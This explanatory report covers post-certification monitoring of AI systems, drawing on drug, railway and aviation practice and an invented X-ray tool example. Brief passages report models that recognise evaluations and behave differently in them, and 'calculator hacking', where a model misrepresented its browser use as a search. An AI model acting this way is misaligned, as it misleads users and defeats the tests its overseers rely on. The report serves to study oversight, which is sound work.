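# Monitoring AI systems after certification: how risks pass from testers to monitors, and what to track in operation

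## What a certificate establishes and what it leaves open

Certification is a formal decision, by an authorised body or under a legal procedure, that a system meets stated requirements for a stated use. Regulators have long required it before a company can sell a new medicine or type of aircraft, and AI systems in sensitive uses increasingly face the same requirement. The decision is based largely on tests, which leave some risks unresolved. Monitoring after certification means watching for those risks while the system is in use, and correcting the system or its certificate when results differ from what people expected based on the tests.

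### From test results to a certificate

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) maintain the common vocabulary for testing and certification. Their *Conformity assessment* (2020) treats testing as measuring one or more characteristics of a thing by a set procedure. AI developers usually say "evaluation", and they use the word both for scoring a model on a fixed set of questions and for looser exercises in which people try to make it misbehave. After the testing, someone reviews whether the tests were suitable and sufficient, decides whether the system meets the requirements, and issues a statement of that decision.

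ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft guide to designing certification schemes, distinguishes a test result, which applies only to the items tested, from a certificate, which can cover the whole product. Whoever signs the certificate is therefore generalizing from a sample to everything the product will do. The draft adds that the certificate's assurance is not in itself a legal guarantee. ISO and IEC reserve "certification" for a statement by a third party that is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the product. They call a provider's own statement a "declaration". Some legal procedures accept the provider's own assessment, which is also certification in the wider sense of the word.

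As well as a set of results, many certifiers want an assurance case, also called a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for the most capable AI models, takes its definition from safety-critical engineering, where the argument holds for "a given application in a given operating environment". The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also ties the argument to a particular training or deployment context. If a hospital moves a system from the emergency department to routine screening, the old argument no longer covers it, even if the software hasn't changed.

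The provider develops the system, or has another firm develop it, and supplies it under its own name. The tester produces or judges the evidence before release, and may be the provider's own evaluation team, an outside evaluator or a certification body. The deployer, such as a hospital or a bank, uses the system in its own work. The monitor is the person or organisation that watches the system in operation; software that does part of the watching is a monitoring tool. The regulator is the public authority that sets the rules and can act when someone breaks them. One organisation often holds two or three of these roles, and providers commonly test and monitor their own products.

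A certificate may carry conditions of use, which are limits people must observe or tasks they must perform in operation for the certificate to remain valid. Aviation works this way, and *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes regulating the most capable AI models on the pattern of US aircraft certification. Approval would come with a deployment card that sets the legal conditions of release, and with instructions for continued safety that prescribe measures after release.

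### Monitoring, audits, incident reports and safeguards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The report's working definition of post-deployment monitoring is any type of measurement, continuous or not, taken after a system enters at least partial working operation. This includes tracking, evaluation and data collection. The definition covers the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, but excludes measurements of the wider world, such as how many firms have adopted AI.

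NIST wanted to find out what practitioners do and where they are stuck. Its staff started with 23 papers, held three workshops in April and May 2025, and expanded the list to 87 papers by following citations and participants' suggestions. The report gives a total of more than 250 participants, but its attendance figures for the separate sessions add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements into six categories of monitoring and a long list of gaps, barriers and open questions. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. The report is therefore good evidence of what practitioners find missing, but much weaker evidence of which methods work, because it tested none.

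A definition of monitoring that includes every kind of measurement needs a stated purpose. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes that purpose as comparing real outcomes with the earlier risk analysis and noticing risks that the analysis missed.

One workshop participant asked how monitoring differs from an audit, and NIST left the question open. The ISO/IEC vocabulary suggests an answer. An auditor gathers information and judges how far something meets specified requirements, so an audit needs a list of requirements and ends in a verdict. A monitor keeps measuring, and may measure things that no requirement covers. The two depend on each other, because an auditor who arrives a year after release can reconstruct little unless someone has kept records. ISO and IEC call the overlap "surveillance", which means repeating assessment activities to keep a certificate valid.

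Incident reporting starts with a harm or near miss that somebody noticed. It can reveal failures that nobody thought to measure. But the failure rate can't be calculated from reports alone, since ten reports may come from a thousand uses or from ten million, and failures that nobody recognises go unreported. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on what the news covers.

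An automatic safeguard blocks an output or action immediately, as when a filter stops a chatbot's reply before the user sees it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that enforced permissions and automatic containment can prevent some harmful actions without anyone having to identify every dangerous behaviour in advance. Monitoring doesn't block anything itself, so it needs a person or mechanism with the authority to respond. The same paper warns that detection without that authority may leave the hazard in place. A safeguard can also fail or block too much for months unless someone counts what it stops and what gets past it.

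### Why testing cannot finish the job

The argument for continued monitoring has four premises:

1. Tests are finite.
2. Test conditions differ from conditions of use.
3. Some models can tell a test from real use.
4. Systems, users and surroundings change after the test.

If any of these is true of a system, the evidence gathered before release leaves part of the risk unmeasured, though there is a serious counterargument to each.

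A system can pass a finite number of tests and still fail later. Suppose it fails with the same probability *p* on every trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a *p* close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the "rule of three". In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to use it when reporting series of operations with no complications. Drug-safety specialists use it in the same way when a trial shows no case of a feared side effect, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

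If a system completes 3,000 independent trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/3,000, or about 1 in 1,000. At a million uses a month, that bound allows up to 1,000 failures a month. The true figure may well be zero, but the test results are consistent with both. The calculation also assumes that the test cases and the cases in use come from the same pool. If they do not, the bound applies only to the kind of cases tested.

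A larger test can lower the bound, but bringing it down to one failure a month at the same volume would take three million trials without a failure. That many trials may be practical for software that runs unattended and whose answers a computer can check, but usually not for a car on a public road. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) discusses reliability targets so high that failure-free testing alone would take an infeasible amount of driving. Statisticians can reduce the testing needed by counting earlier evidence, but that evidence has to justify confidence in the system. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that a cautious form of Bayesian inference, which combines test results with this prior confidence, could make the remaining testing feasible if the prior confidence is already fairly high.

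*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use test sets of hundreds or thousands of queries to forecast risks in language models that process billions a day. The method estimates, for each query, the probability *p* that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, so a query that gets a harmless answer on one try can still carry a small measurable risk. It converts each *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), fits a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the number of queries, and extends the line to larger volumes. When 900 samples were used to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method greatly reduces the problem of small test sets, but an error of a factor of ten could still mean 1,000 failures where 100 were forecast. It also assumes that test queries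 and real queries come from the same distribution.

Test results often do not carry over to operation. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on the test's format, so a model's score in one format is weak evidence about a product that uses another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between pre-release results and real-world performance, and cites error-prone models whose benchmark scores were close to those of more reliable ones.

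Field trials test a system under real conditions, which removes much of the artificiality of testing. They can also limit the danger by starting with little exposure and allowing somewhat more after each period of safe operation. But the results are still hard to analyse statistically. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) observes that successive decisions by one self-driving vehicle may depend on one another, so the usual assumption of independent cases is "only approximate, at best". It also shows that logs which record failures without their type (such as a missed hazard or a needless intervention) can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. Under NIST's definition, a system in partial working operation is already past deployment, so measurements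 in a field trial on real work count as monitoring. Relying on field trials therefore means accepting that the system must be monitored in use, and the remaining question is when monitoring can stop.

The ability to tell tests from real use matters for general-purpose language models but hardly at all for a simple image classifier. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects published evidence that current models recognise evaluations and behave differently in them, so a good test score may not hold in real use.

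More realistic tests are the natural remedy, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for them. The OpenAI team took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, and after release the team ran the same graders on real traffic. Over 60 pairs of behaviour and model release, forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Signs that the model recognised a test were nearly as rare in the simulated conversations as in real traffic.

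That is impressive, but some forecasts were wrong. The graders looked, among other things, for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. For GPT-5.4 the team forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The team learned of this error only because it kept measuring after release. Williams and colleagues trace most of it to differences between the simulated and the real software environment, which engineers can reduce. Rare disasters are harder to forecast, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Past conversations are also a poor guide once people find new uses for a model.

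As I read the evidence, better tests are the wrong response to changes that happen after testing, because no test can sample conditions that have not yet occurred.

Tests before release cannot sample conditions that arise only later. A change in conditions over time is usually called drift, and it can occur in the inputs, in the relation between inputs and correct answers, or in how people use the system. Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) add in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* that only some shifts matter. For example, newer cars may accelerate differently and come in different colours, and a monitor of a driving system has to work out which of these changes affects safety.

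A provider can respond by freezing the model. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, test evidence supports a reliability claim only for the version tested, so a frozen model keeps its evidence. But patients, customers, equipment and working habits go on changing around the software, and the freeze also delays repairs to known faults. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than it changed between one model and the next. The comparison is not clean, because OpenAI also adjusted the models' standing instructions during those periods, but it suggests that a fixed model version does not guarantee a fixed failure rate.

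The premises establish a gap in the evidence. Drift is the strongest argument for it, because no improvement in testing removes drift. Monitoring may not be able to fill the gap. Shen and colleagues caution that methods for spotting anomalies may miss unintended effects, because they need some prior specification of what counts as an anomaly. Monitors also cannot count a system's errors if they never learn the correct answers. Monitoring also costs money, and the ISO/IEC draft on certification schemes advises weighing the assurance that surveillance adds against its cost.

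### An invented example: a tool for chest X-rays

Suppose a provider sells a tool that flags suspected collapsed lung on chest X-rays. In certification, it found 460 of 500 cases, a sensitivity (the share of true cases that it flags) of 92%. Its specificity (the share of X-rays without the condition that it does not flag) was 95%. All the patients were adults, X-rayed at three hospitals on two makes of scanner. The certificate states a sensitivity of at least 90%. The tool is then used in 20 hospitals that each take 5,000 X-rays a month, 1% of which show the condition.

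The 92% comes from a sample, so it has a margin of error. The standard error is the square root of 0.92 × 0.08 / 500, or about 1.2 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 2.4 points either way. The true sensitivity could plausibly lie between 89.6% and 94.4%, and the bottom of that range is just below the certified 90%. A one-sided lower limit, which allows only for the true value being lower, is almost exactly 90%, so the claim only just passes.

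The 20 hospitals take 100,000 X-rays a month, of which 1,000 show a collapsed lung. At 92% sensitivity, the tool correctly flags 920 of these and misses 80. It also raises 4,950 false flags, so only about one flag in six is correct. At the certified minimum sensitivity of 90%, it would miss 100 cases a month. These errors are consistent with the certificate. The missed cases are part of the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after design measures and testing and that someone has decided to accept.

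The margin of 2.4 points covers only chance variation among patients like those in the test. At least 17 of the 20 hospitals were not in the test. The 92% is an average over three hospitals, and the tool may have done much worse at one of them. The test included only adults and two makes of scanner, so a sensible certificate would restrict use to those, and someone would then have to check that hospitals comply. The test also did not show what happens when radiologists get used to the tool and look less carefully at the X-rays it doesn't flag. Even among adults scanned on the tested makes, a form of the condition that was absent from all 500 test cases could still, by the rule of three, account for 0.6% of cases, which is six patients a month.

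## Which risks are carried over from testing

Testers can leave five kinds of item for a monitor:

- A known risk accepted at a measured level. The testers have seen the failure and estimated its rate, and someone has decided that the rate is tolerable. The monitor checks that it stays near the estimate.
- A suspected risk. Some evidence points to it, such as a few odd results or failures in similar systems, but too little to confirm it. The monitor tries to find out whether it is real.
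- Missing information. The tests left out a group of people or a setting, so nobody knows how the system performs there.
- An assumption on which the test result rests. If it becomes false, the result no longer applies, even if the system works exactly as before.
- A condition of use. The monitor checks that people comply with it.

An assumption differs from a condition of use because nobody has promised to keep it true. A certifier can turn an assumption, such as "radiologists will read every X-ray", into a condition by making hospitals responsible for it in the certificate.

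Other risks are missing from the testers' list because nobody has thought of them. A monitor who watches only the listed items will probably miss these, so the monitor also needs open-ended sources, such as free-text complaints or regular reviews of a random sample of cases.

### How medicines regulators sort risks

The classes of known risk, suspected risk and missing information come from drug regulation. Companies that apply to sell a new medicine in the European Union must submit a risk management plan, and the European Medicines Agency's *Guidance on the format of the risk management plan (RMP)* (2018) sets out what it must contain. The plan's safety specification lists the medicine's identified risks, potential risks and missing information. An identified risk is a harm that sufficient scientific evidence shows the medicine causes. A potential risk is a harm that there is reason to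 suspect the medicine causes, but too little evidence to conclude that it does. Missing information is a gap in knowledge about certain patients or a certain kind of use.

The company lists only "important" risks, meaning those that affect the balance of benefits and risks, or would if confirmed. For example, the agency doesn't count irreversible loss of fertility as important for a medicine taken almost entirely by people over 60.

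The company then writes a pharmacovigilance plan for investigating the listed concerns after approval. Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment and prevention of medicines' adverse effects. The international guideline for these plans comes from the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common rules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published it as *E2E Pharmacovigilance Planning* (2005). Under the guideline, every medicine gets routine monitoring. The company collects reports of suspected reactions, sends regulators urgent and periodic reports, and looks for signs of new problems. "No extra action" therefore means that the company does only this routine monitoring.

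The European Medicines Agency gives examples of the follow-up that different entries call for. Suppose trials show that a medicine sometimes causes Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction, at a rate the regulator accepts. If doctors know how to manage the reaction, routine reporting may be enough. If later reports raise a new concern, the company should consider a study to measure the rate. When trials show that another medicine causes life-threatening heart problems but are too small to show how often, the regulator can require such a study from the start.

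If a medicine causes cancer in animals at relevant doses, and the human trials were too short or too small to settle whether it does so in people, cancer is listed as a potential risk. The ICH guideline calls for further investigation of any important potential risk.

Regulators can require studies as conditions of the authorisation (category 1), as specific obligations under a conditional or exceptional authorisation (category 2), or outside those two arrangements (category 3). For each important issue, ICH asks the company to state its objective, the proposed action and the reason for it, how it will monitor the issue, and the milestones for reporting. The company can set a milestone by estimating when enough people will have taken the medicine for the suspected effect to show.

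The agency treats missing information as a safety concern only if the company has a scientific reason to expect a different result in the untested group, or some other good reason to collect more data. A lack of data on patients with severe kidney disease would qualify if trials excluded them and their bodies might process the medicine differently.

This test works less well for AI because an engineer may have no theory that predicts which scanner will cause errors in an image classifier, whereas a pharmacologist can often predict which organ will matter for a drug. For an AI system, it is safer to list an untested group unless there is a good reason to expect similar performance.

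Risks can also be removed from the list. *Risk Management Plans* (Esslinger, Quinn and colleagues, 2022) describes how the drug company Janssen applied the European rules introduced in 2017. A potential risk becomes an identified risk if the evidence for it strengthens. The company can remove it if the evidence fails to support a causal link, or if no further monitoring could reasonably be expected to clarify it. Janssen's procedure substantially shortened the lists for most of its products, and regulators usually agreed to the changes. Shorter lists help people concentrate on work they can do. But a risk that nobody can study may still be real, so removing it is little evidence that the product is safe. Esslinger and colleagues, who worked for Janssen companies, did not measure whether the shorter lists led to earlier detection of harm.

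AI developers record such gaps less consistently. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) proposes standard cards for documenting a system's intended use, data, model and operation. These cards build on earlier "data cards", which describe a dataset and record its "known unknowns". According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, most organisations still do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

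### Rofecoxib: a suspected risk that stayed open too long

The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, is a hard test for this classification. A warning sign appeared in 2000, but Merck did not withdraw the drug until September 2004. ICH endorsed its guideline two months later, so we can only sort rofecoxib's risks into these classes in hindsight.

The FDA approved rofecoxib in May 1999. Older painkillers such as naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2, and can cause stomach ulcers. Rofecoxib mainly blocks COX-2, which makes it easier on the stomach. About 5,000 patients had taken it in trials before approval, with no clear excess of heart attacks. But researchers already knew that drugs of this type reduced the body's production of prostacyclin, which helps prevent blood clots, while leaving a substance that promotes clots largely unaffected. Rofecoxib therefore had a plausible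 way of causing heart attacks, but no one had confirmed that it did.

Bombardier, Laine and colleagues (2000) reported the VIGOR trial in *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen in Patients with Rheumatoid Arthritis*. In the trial, 8,076 patients took either rofecoxib or naproxen for a median of nine months. Patients on rofecoxib had about half the rate of serious stomach and upper bowel problems (2.1 per 100 patient-years, against 4.5 on naproxen), but more of them had heart attacks (0.4% against 0.1%). The paper left out three heart attacks in the rofecoxib group that occurred after its cut-off date. Including them brings the count to 20 on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen.

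Either rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them, and VIGOR had no placebo group to show which. Merck favoured the second explanation, because naproxen stops blood platelets from clumping, as aspirin does. On the full count, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks to account for the whole difference. Aspirin prevented 44% in the Physicians' Health Study, a large trial in American doctors. But VIGOR had few heart attacks, and the 95% interval on the published figures ran from a reduction of about 30% to about 90%, which includes an effect the size of aspirin's.

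Other trials seemed to support Merck. Konstam, Weir and colleagues (2001), some of them Merck employees, pooled 23 trials in *Cardiovascular Thrombotic Events in Controlled, Clinical Trials of Rofecoxib*. The relative risk of a heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death was 0.84 compared with placebo, which suggests no harm, but the confidence interval extended to 1.38, so the data could not rule out a 38% increase in risk.

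Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004) reached the opposite conclusion in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*. They pooled the trials available by the end of 2000, estimated a relative risk of heart attack of 2.30 (interval 1.22 to 4.33), and argued that Merck should have withdrawn the drug years earlier. Their analysis combined placebo with other painkillers as comparators, so it relied heavily on VIGOR. In my view, the evidence at the end of 2000 justified an urgent placebo-controlled study and a prominent warning, but did not yet prove that rofecoxib caused the additional heart attacks.

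The answer came from a trial designed to test whether rofecoxib prevented bowel polyps, reported by Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*. Among 2,586 patients, 46 on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo had heart attacks, strokes or other events caused by clots. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years, a difference of about 7,200 events per million patient-years of use. Merck withdrew the drug when it learned of these results.

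Routine reporting was unlikely to settle the question sooner. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, and a doctor who sees one has little reason to suspect a painkiller. The FDA guideline recommends reviewing how often an event occurs in similar patients who do not take the medicine, and warns that a problem may exist even when there is no signal. In 2002 the FDA added the VIGOR findings to rofecoxib's label, but their cause was still unresolved.

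The ICH classes would have correctly categorized the risk of heart attacks in 1999, but they would not have limited how long it could stay in that category. A suspected risk of serious harm needs a study that can confirm or refute it, a date for the result, and an agreed response if the result is late.

### When to carry a risk over and when to refuse release

Four questions help decide what to do with an item at the end of testing:

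1. How severe is the harm?
2. How uncertain is its rate after the tests?
3. How likely is it that use will change in a way that alters the rate?
4. Could a monitor notice a problem, and could someone act on it, in time?

If the harm is mild and its rate is well known and stable, routine reporting is enough. If the harm is serious and its rate is uncertain or likely to change, the tester should hand the risk to a named monitor, as long as monitoring could lead to action in time. If it could not, the provider and certifier have to decide how to deal with the risk before release.

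A monitor can rarely save the first person harmed, so "in time" has to refer to the total harm before anyone stops it. A rough estimate is

*H* = *r* × *n* × (*d* + *a*),

where *r* is the extra chance of harm per use, *n* is the number of uses a month, *d* is the time to detection and *a* is the time from detection to effective action, both in months. Suppose an update to the invented X-ray tool cuts its sensitivity from 92% to 82%. The tool then misses 100 more cases a month. If the monitor needs two months to notice and the provider takes another month to fix it, *H* is 300 missed cases. If the monitor notices within a week and hospitals switch the tool off that day, it is about 25. The certifier can compare these figures with the harm it is prepared to accept.

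Sometimes no realistic monitoring arrangement makes *H* acceptable. A single event may be catastrophic, or the harm may appear years after exposure, when millions of people have already used the product. The release may also be irreversible, as when a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and strangers copy them. A drug that causes birth defects raises a similar problem, because a report about one damaged pregnancy comes too late for that child. Esslinger and colleagues list pregnancy prevention programmes and controlled access, which act before exposure, among the measures that companies use.

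The case for holding back a useful system is strongest when a possible harm is severe, its rate is uncertain and monitoring would come too late. Nobody can then weigh the harm against the benefit or correct a mistake, so refusal may be reasonable even if nobody has observed the harm. Delay can also lead to deaths, and regulators do approve medicines with fatal side effects when the disease is worse, but they have enough evidence to make that comparison. A severe risk can be accepted at a measured level, even if no monitor could prevent an individual case.

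Tests may be unable to measure a very rare risk, as the rule of three shows. The provider can then limit how many people are exposed, remove the dangerous function, or add a safeguard that testers can check directly. A gradual release helps only if early harms are tolerable and show up quickly, which rules out a single catastrophe or harm that takes ten years to appear. If none of these measures makes the possible harm acceptable, the certifier should refuse certification. European drug law has a comparable limit. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Annex I* (2024) explains that regulators cannot authorise a medicine with unacceptable gaps in knowledge, even if those gaps are listed as missing information.

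### The X-ray tool's list

For the invented X-ray tool, assume that the certificate restricts use to adults and the two tested makes of scanner. The testers might then draw up this list:

| Item | Class | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The tool misses about 80 cases a month | Known risk, accepted | Check that the rate holds |
| The tool may recognise chest drains instead of collapsed lungs | Suspected risk | Study patients without drains |
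| Few adults in the test were X-rayed lying down | Missing information | Review a sample of these patients |
| Radiologists read every X-ray carefully, flagged or not | Assumption | Check how often they catch the tool's misses |
| Scanners process images as they did in the test | Assumption | Hospitals report scanner updates |
| Children | Condition of use: adults only | Count breaches |
| A third make of scanner | Condition of use: tested makes only | Test before lifting the limit |
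| The tool crashes and staff take the missing flag for a clear X-ray | Not carried over | Provider adds a "not analysed" warning before release |

The suspicion about chest drains comes from real systems. Doctors insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung, so many X-rays of the condition also show a drain. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) examined a model of this kind in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for those without. Patients without drains include those not yet treated, for whom a flag is most useful. The European Medicines Agency likewise treats a harm as a potential risk of a medicine if other medicines in its class are known to cause it.

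Children and the third make of scanner would count as missing information if the certificate allowed them. The risk remains even when the certificate excludes them, because a busy emergency department may still use the tool on a child. When the European Medicines Agency expects doctors to use an adult medicine in children, and there is evidence of a particular danger, it wants the company to name that danger, for example as "severe bleeding [in off-label paediatric use]" rather than "off-label use in children". The X-ray tool's list could similarly name missed collapsed lungs in children, if testers had reason to suspect this problem.

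Careless reading by radiologists could do more damage than a moderate fall in the tool's accuracy. If radiologists catch 90% of the 80 cases that the tool misses each month, eight patients go undiagnosed. If they come to trust the tool and catch only half, 40 go undiagnosed, but a monitor who tracks only the tool's certified sensitivity would still see 92% and not notice the change.

Suppose the provider later proposes letting the tool clear unflagged X-rays without a radiologist reading them. No radiologist would then see any of the 80 missed cases, and a large collapse can kill quickly. The monitor would also lose the radiologists' reports, which are the main way to find out when the tool has missed something. The certifier should refuse this use until the provider has tested it in a trial where radiologists still read every X-ray.

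## How a risk is handed over

The testers' list for the X-ray tool has entries such as "study patients without drains" and "hospitals report scanner updates", but nobody has agreed to do either yet. Assigning these tasks requires a handover, a recorded transfer in which the testers give a monitor a named risk, along with the duty and the means to watch it, and the monitor accepts.

### The parts of a handover

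A complete handover has eight parts:

- a named risk, described precisely enough that two people would agree on whether it has occurred
- the evidence so far, and its limits
- a task to perform or an indicator to measure (an indicator is a quantity whose changes say something about the risk, and it needs an alarm level, a value fixed in advance at which a stated action must follow)
- a named recipient who accepts in writing
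- access to the data
- money and skilled people
- authority to stop the system, or a fast way to reach someone who has it
- a route back to the testers, for questions and for results

Railway, aviation and health rules each contain several of these parts. Leaving one out causes a recognisable problem. A monitor who never learns the limits of the evidence may assume that a result from three hospitals holds in all 20. A monitor without authority to intervene can only record the harm. If the monitor's findings don't reach the testers, they will probably leave the same gap in the test of the next version.

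Acceptance matters because the recipient knows things the testers don't, for example that a hospital has no radiologist on site at night. People who are free to refuse a task also have a reason to check beforehand whether they can do it.

Telling someone about a risk discloses it but does not hand it over. *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026) describes disclosure under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The manufacturer must state the residual risks in the instructions, the manual or the label, but it does not have to show a hospital its risk file. Hospital staff may therefore read that the X-ray tool misses some cases, even though no one there has agreed to count them. Disclosure is enough for risks that need only routine reporting, and it takes far less work than a handover.

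A disclaimer shifts the blame without giving the recipient the means to act. Suppose the X-ray tool's contract makes hospitals responsible for verifying its accuracy, while the provider withholds the logs and forbids independent testing. A court might hold a hospital to that clause, but the hospital still can't verify the tool's accuracy. One way to tell a handover from a disclaimer is to ask what the recipient will do in the first week, and with which data.

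The right recipient of a risk is often the provider's own monitoring team rather than a hospital, because the provider knows the model best, can compare results from every customer and is usually the only party able to repair it. A written handover is still useful within one company, because testers move on to the next product and any doubts they haven't written down are lost. When a hospital is the recipient, it monitors the risk, but the provider still has to fix the problems the hospital finds.

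### Railway signalling: conditions that travel with the product

EN 50129 is the European standard for the safety of electronic signalling systems. NEN, the Dutch standards institute, issued the 2018 edition as *Railway applications* (2018). In May 2026 CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, replaced that edition with *Railway Application* (2026).

Under the 2018 edition, the supplier of a signalling product writes a safety case with a section that lists the "safety-related application conditions", the rules and constraints people must follow when they use the product. They cover configuration, installation, maintenance, fault-finding and operation, as well as which software versions work with which data.

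Several teams usually work on a signalling product in turn. A company may build a general-purpose device for operating signals. A second team then uses the device in an interlocking designed for a whole class of stations. An interlocking is the system that stops signals from giving trains conflicting routes. A third team installs that interlocking at one station. Each safety case must include any unfulfilled conditions from the earlier ones. At the station, the installers must show that every condition is either fulfilled or "correctly addressed to operation and maintenance".

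The recipient is the railway duty holder, the body with overall accountability for operating the railway. Before the handover, it receives the safety case and an independent assessor's report, then decides whether to accept the system. It is also responsible for setting the tolerable hazard rates in advance. These rates specify how often each dangerous condition may arise.

After the handover, staff must follow the monitoring and maintenance procedures in the safety case. Anyone who proposes a change must assess its effect on safety, and if it could affect safety, the engineers repeat the relevant part of the safety process. If the first installation produces further test evidence in operation, the engineers add it to the safety cases, so that monitors can pass findings back to the testers.

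Railways can reuse one another's acceptance of a generic product, but the 2018 edition does not allow this for a specific installation. Under the same rule, all 20 hospitals could rely on the same certification tests for the X-ray tool, but each would have to show that its own scanners and staffing meet the conditions. The NEN text does not specify who does the work at each stage of acceptance, so the supplier and the railway have to agree on that.

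### Aircraft: checks calculated from failure rates

Some aircraft parts can fail without anyone noticing, which aviation engineers call a latent failure. A backup, for example, does nothing while the main unit works, so a failed backup looks the same as a working one. If the main unit then fails too, the aircraft may crash.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) handles this risk with certification maintenance requirements (*Certification Maintenance Requirements*, 2011). Each is a scheduled maintenance task that becomes an operating limitation of the type certificate, the approval of the aircraft's design. Most come from a numerical safety analysis. A failure that would destroy the aircraft must have a probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less, and how long a latent failure can go unnoticed is a key part of that calculation.

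An invented case shows how the analysis leads to a date in a mechanic's calendar. Suppose the main unit fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ an hour and the target for losing both units is 10⁻⁹ an hour. If the two fail independently, the rate of losing both is the main unit's failure rate multiplied by *q*, the share of the time for which the backup is dead:

10⁻⁵ × *q* ≤ 10⁻⁹, so *q* ≤ 10⁻⁴.

The backup may be dead for at most one hour in 10,000. Suppose it fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶ an hour and a mechanic tests it every *T* hours. Just after a test, the chance that it is dead is zero. The chance then rises steadily to about 10⁻⁶ × *T* just before the next test, so the average is half of that:

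10⁻⁶ × *T* / 2 ≤ 10⁻⁴, so *T* ≤ 200 hours.

Without a test at least every 200 hours, the safety analysis no longer supports the certificate.

This result assumes that the test finds every dead backup. If the mechanic misses half of them, a backup that fails stays dead for one and a half intervals on average instead of half an interval, and *T* has to fall to about 67 hours. The result also assumes that the two units fail independently, which matters even more. Suppose 1% of the main unit's failures have a cause that also disables the backup, such as a shared power supply. Both units then fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁷ an hour, which is 100 times the target, and testing the backup more often does not lower that rate.

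The manufacturer's proposal for each check should name the failure it is meant to detect, the dangerous condition that failure could lead to, the task and the interval. A committee of manufacturers, airlines and FAA specialists discusses the proposals before the FAA approves them, so the people who will do the work have a say. The committee can sometimes lengthen one interval by shortening another. But once it decides to make a task a certification requirement, the interval should depend only on the safety analysis.

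The FAA also limits what a manufacturer can pass on in this way. If a practical and reliable warning system could detect the failure, the manufacturer should build one instead of relying on mechanics to find it. It should not use these checks to add a safety margin for worries that arise late in approval. An AI provider does something similar when, shortly before release, it turns an unresolved test result into a monthly task for hospitals.

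The 2011 circular is advisory, and a manufacturer may propose another method. But the checks bind operators once the FAA has approved them as a limit of the certificate. The FAA listed the circular as active in 2026 and has released a draft of the next version, also titled *Certification Maintenance Requirements*, for public comment.

### Why the aviation calculation rarely works for AI

AI systems seldom have failure rates that engineers can use in such a calculation. Hardware wears out or breaks at random, and engineers can estimate how often from records of many similar parts. The railway standard separates these random faults from systematic ones, which come from human errors in specification, design, installation or maintenance. According to the NEN text, engineers can quantify only the random faults. For systematic faults, they rely on good methods and technical defences.

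A trained model's errors resemble systematic faults. The X-ray tool doesn't wear out, and if it misses a collapsed lung on one image, it will normally miss it again on the same image. Testers can still count how often it fails in a particular group of patients, so the 8% miss rate is meaningful. But that rate depends on both the tool and the patients, and it can change when either does.

It is also doubtful that the radiologist, who is the tool's backup, fails independently of it, because both are likely to find the same small collapses difficult. The tool may also make the radiologist less attentive, a problem that backup parts in aircraft don't have. The earlier figure of eight undiagnosed patients a month assumed that radiologists catch 90% of the tool's misses. If they catch 90% of all collapsed lungs but do worse on those the tool misses, the true number could be several times higher.

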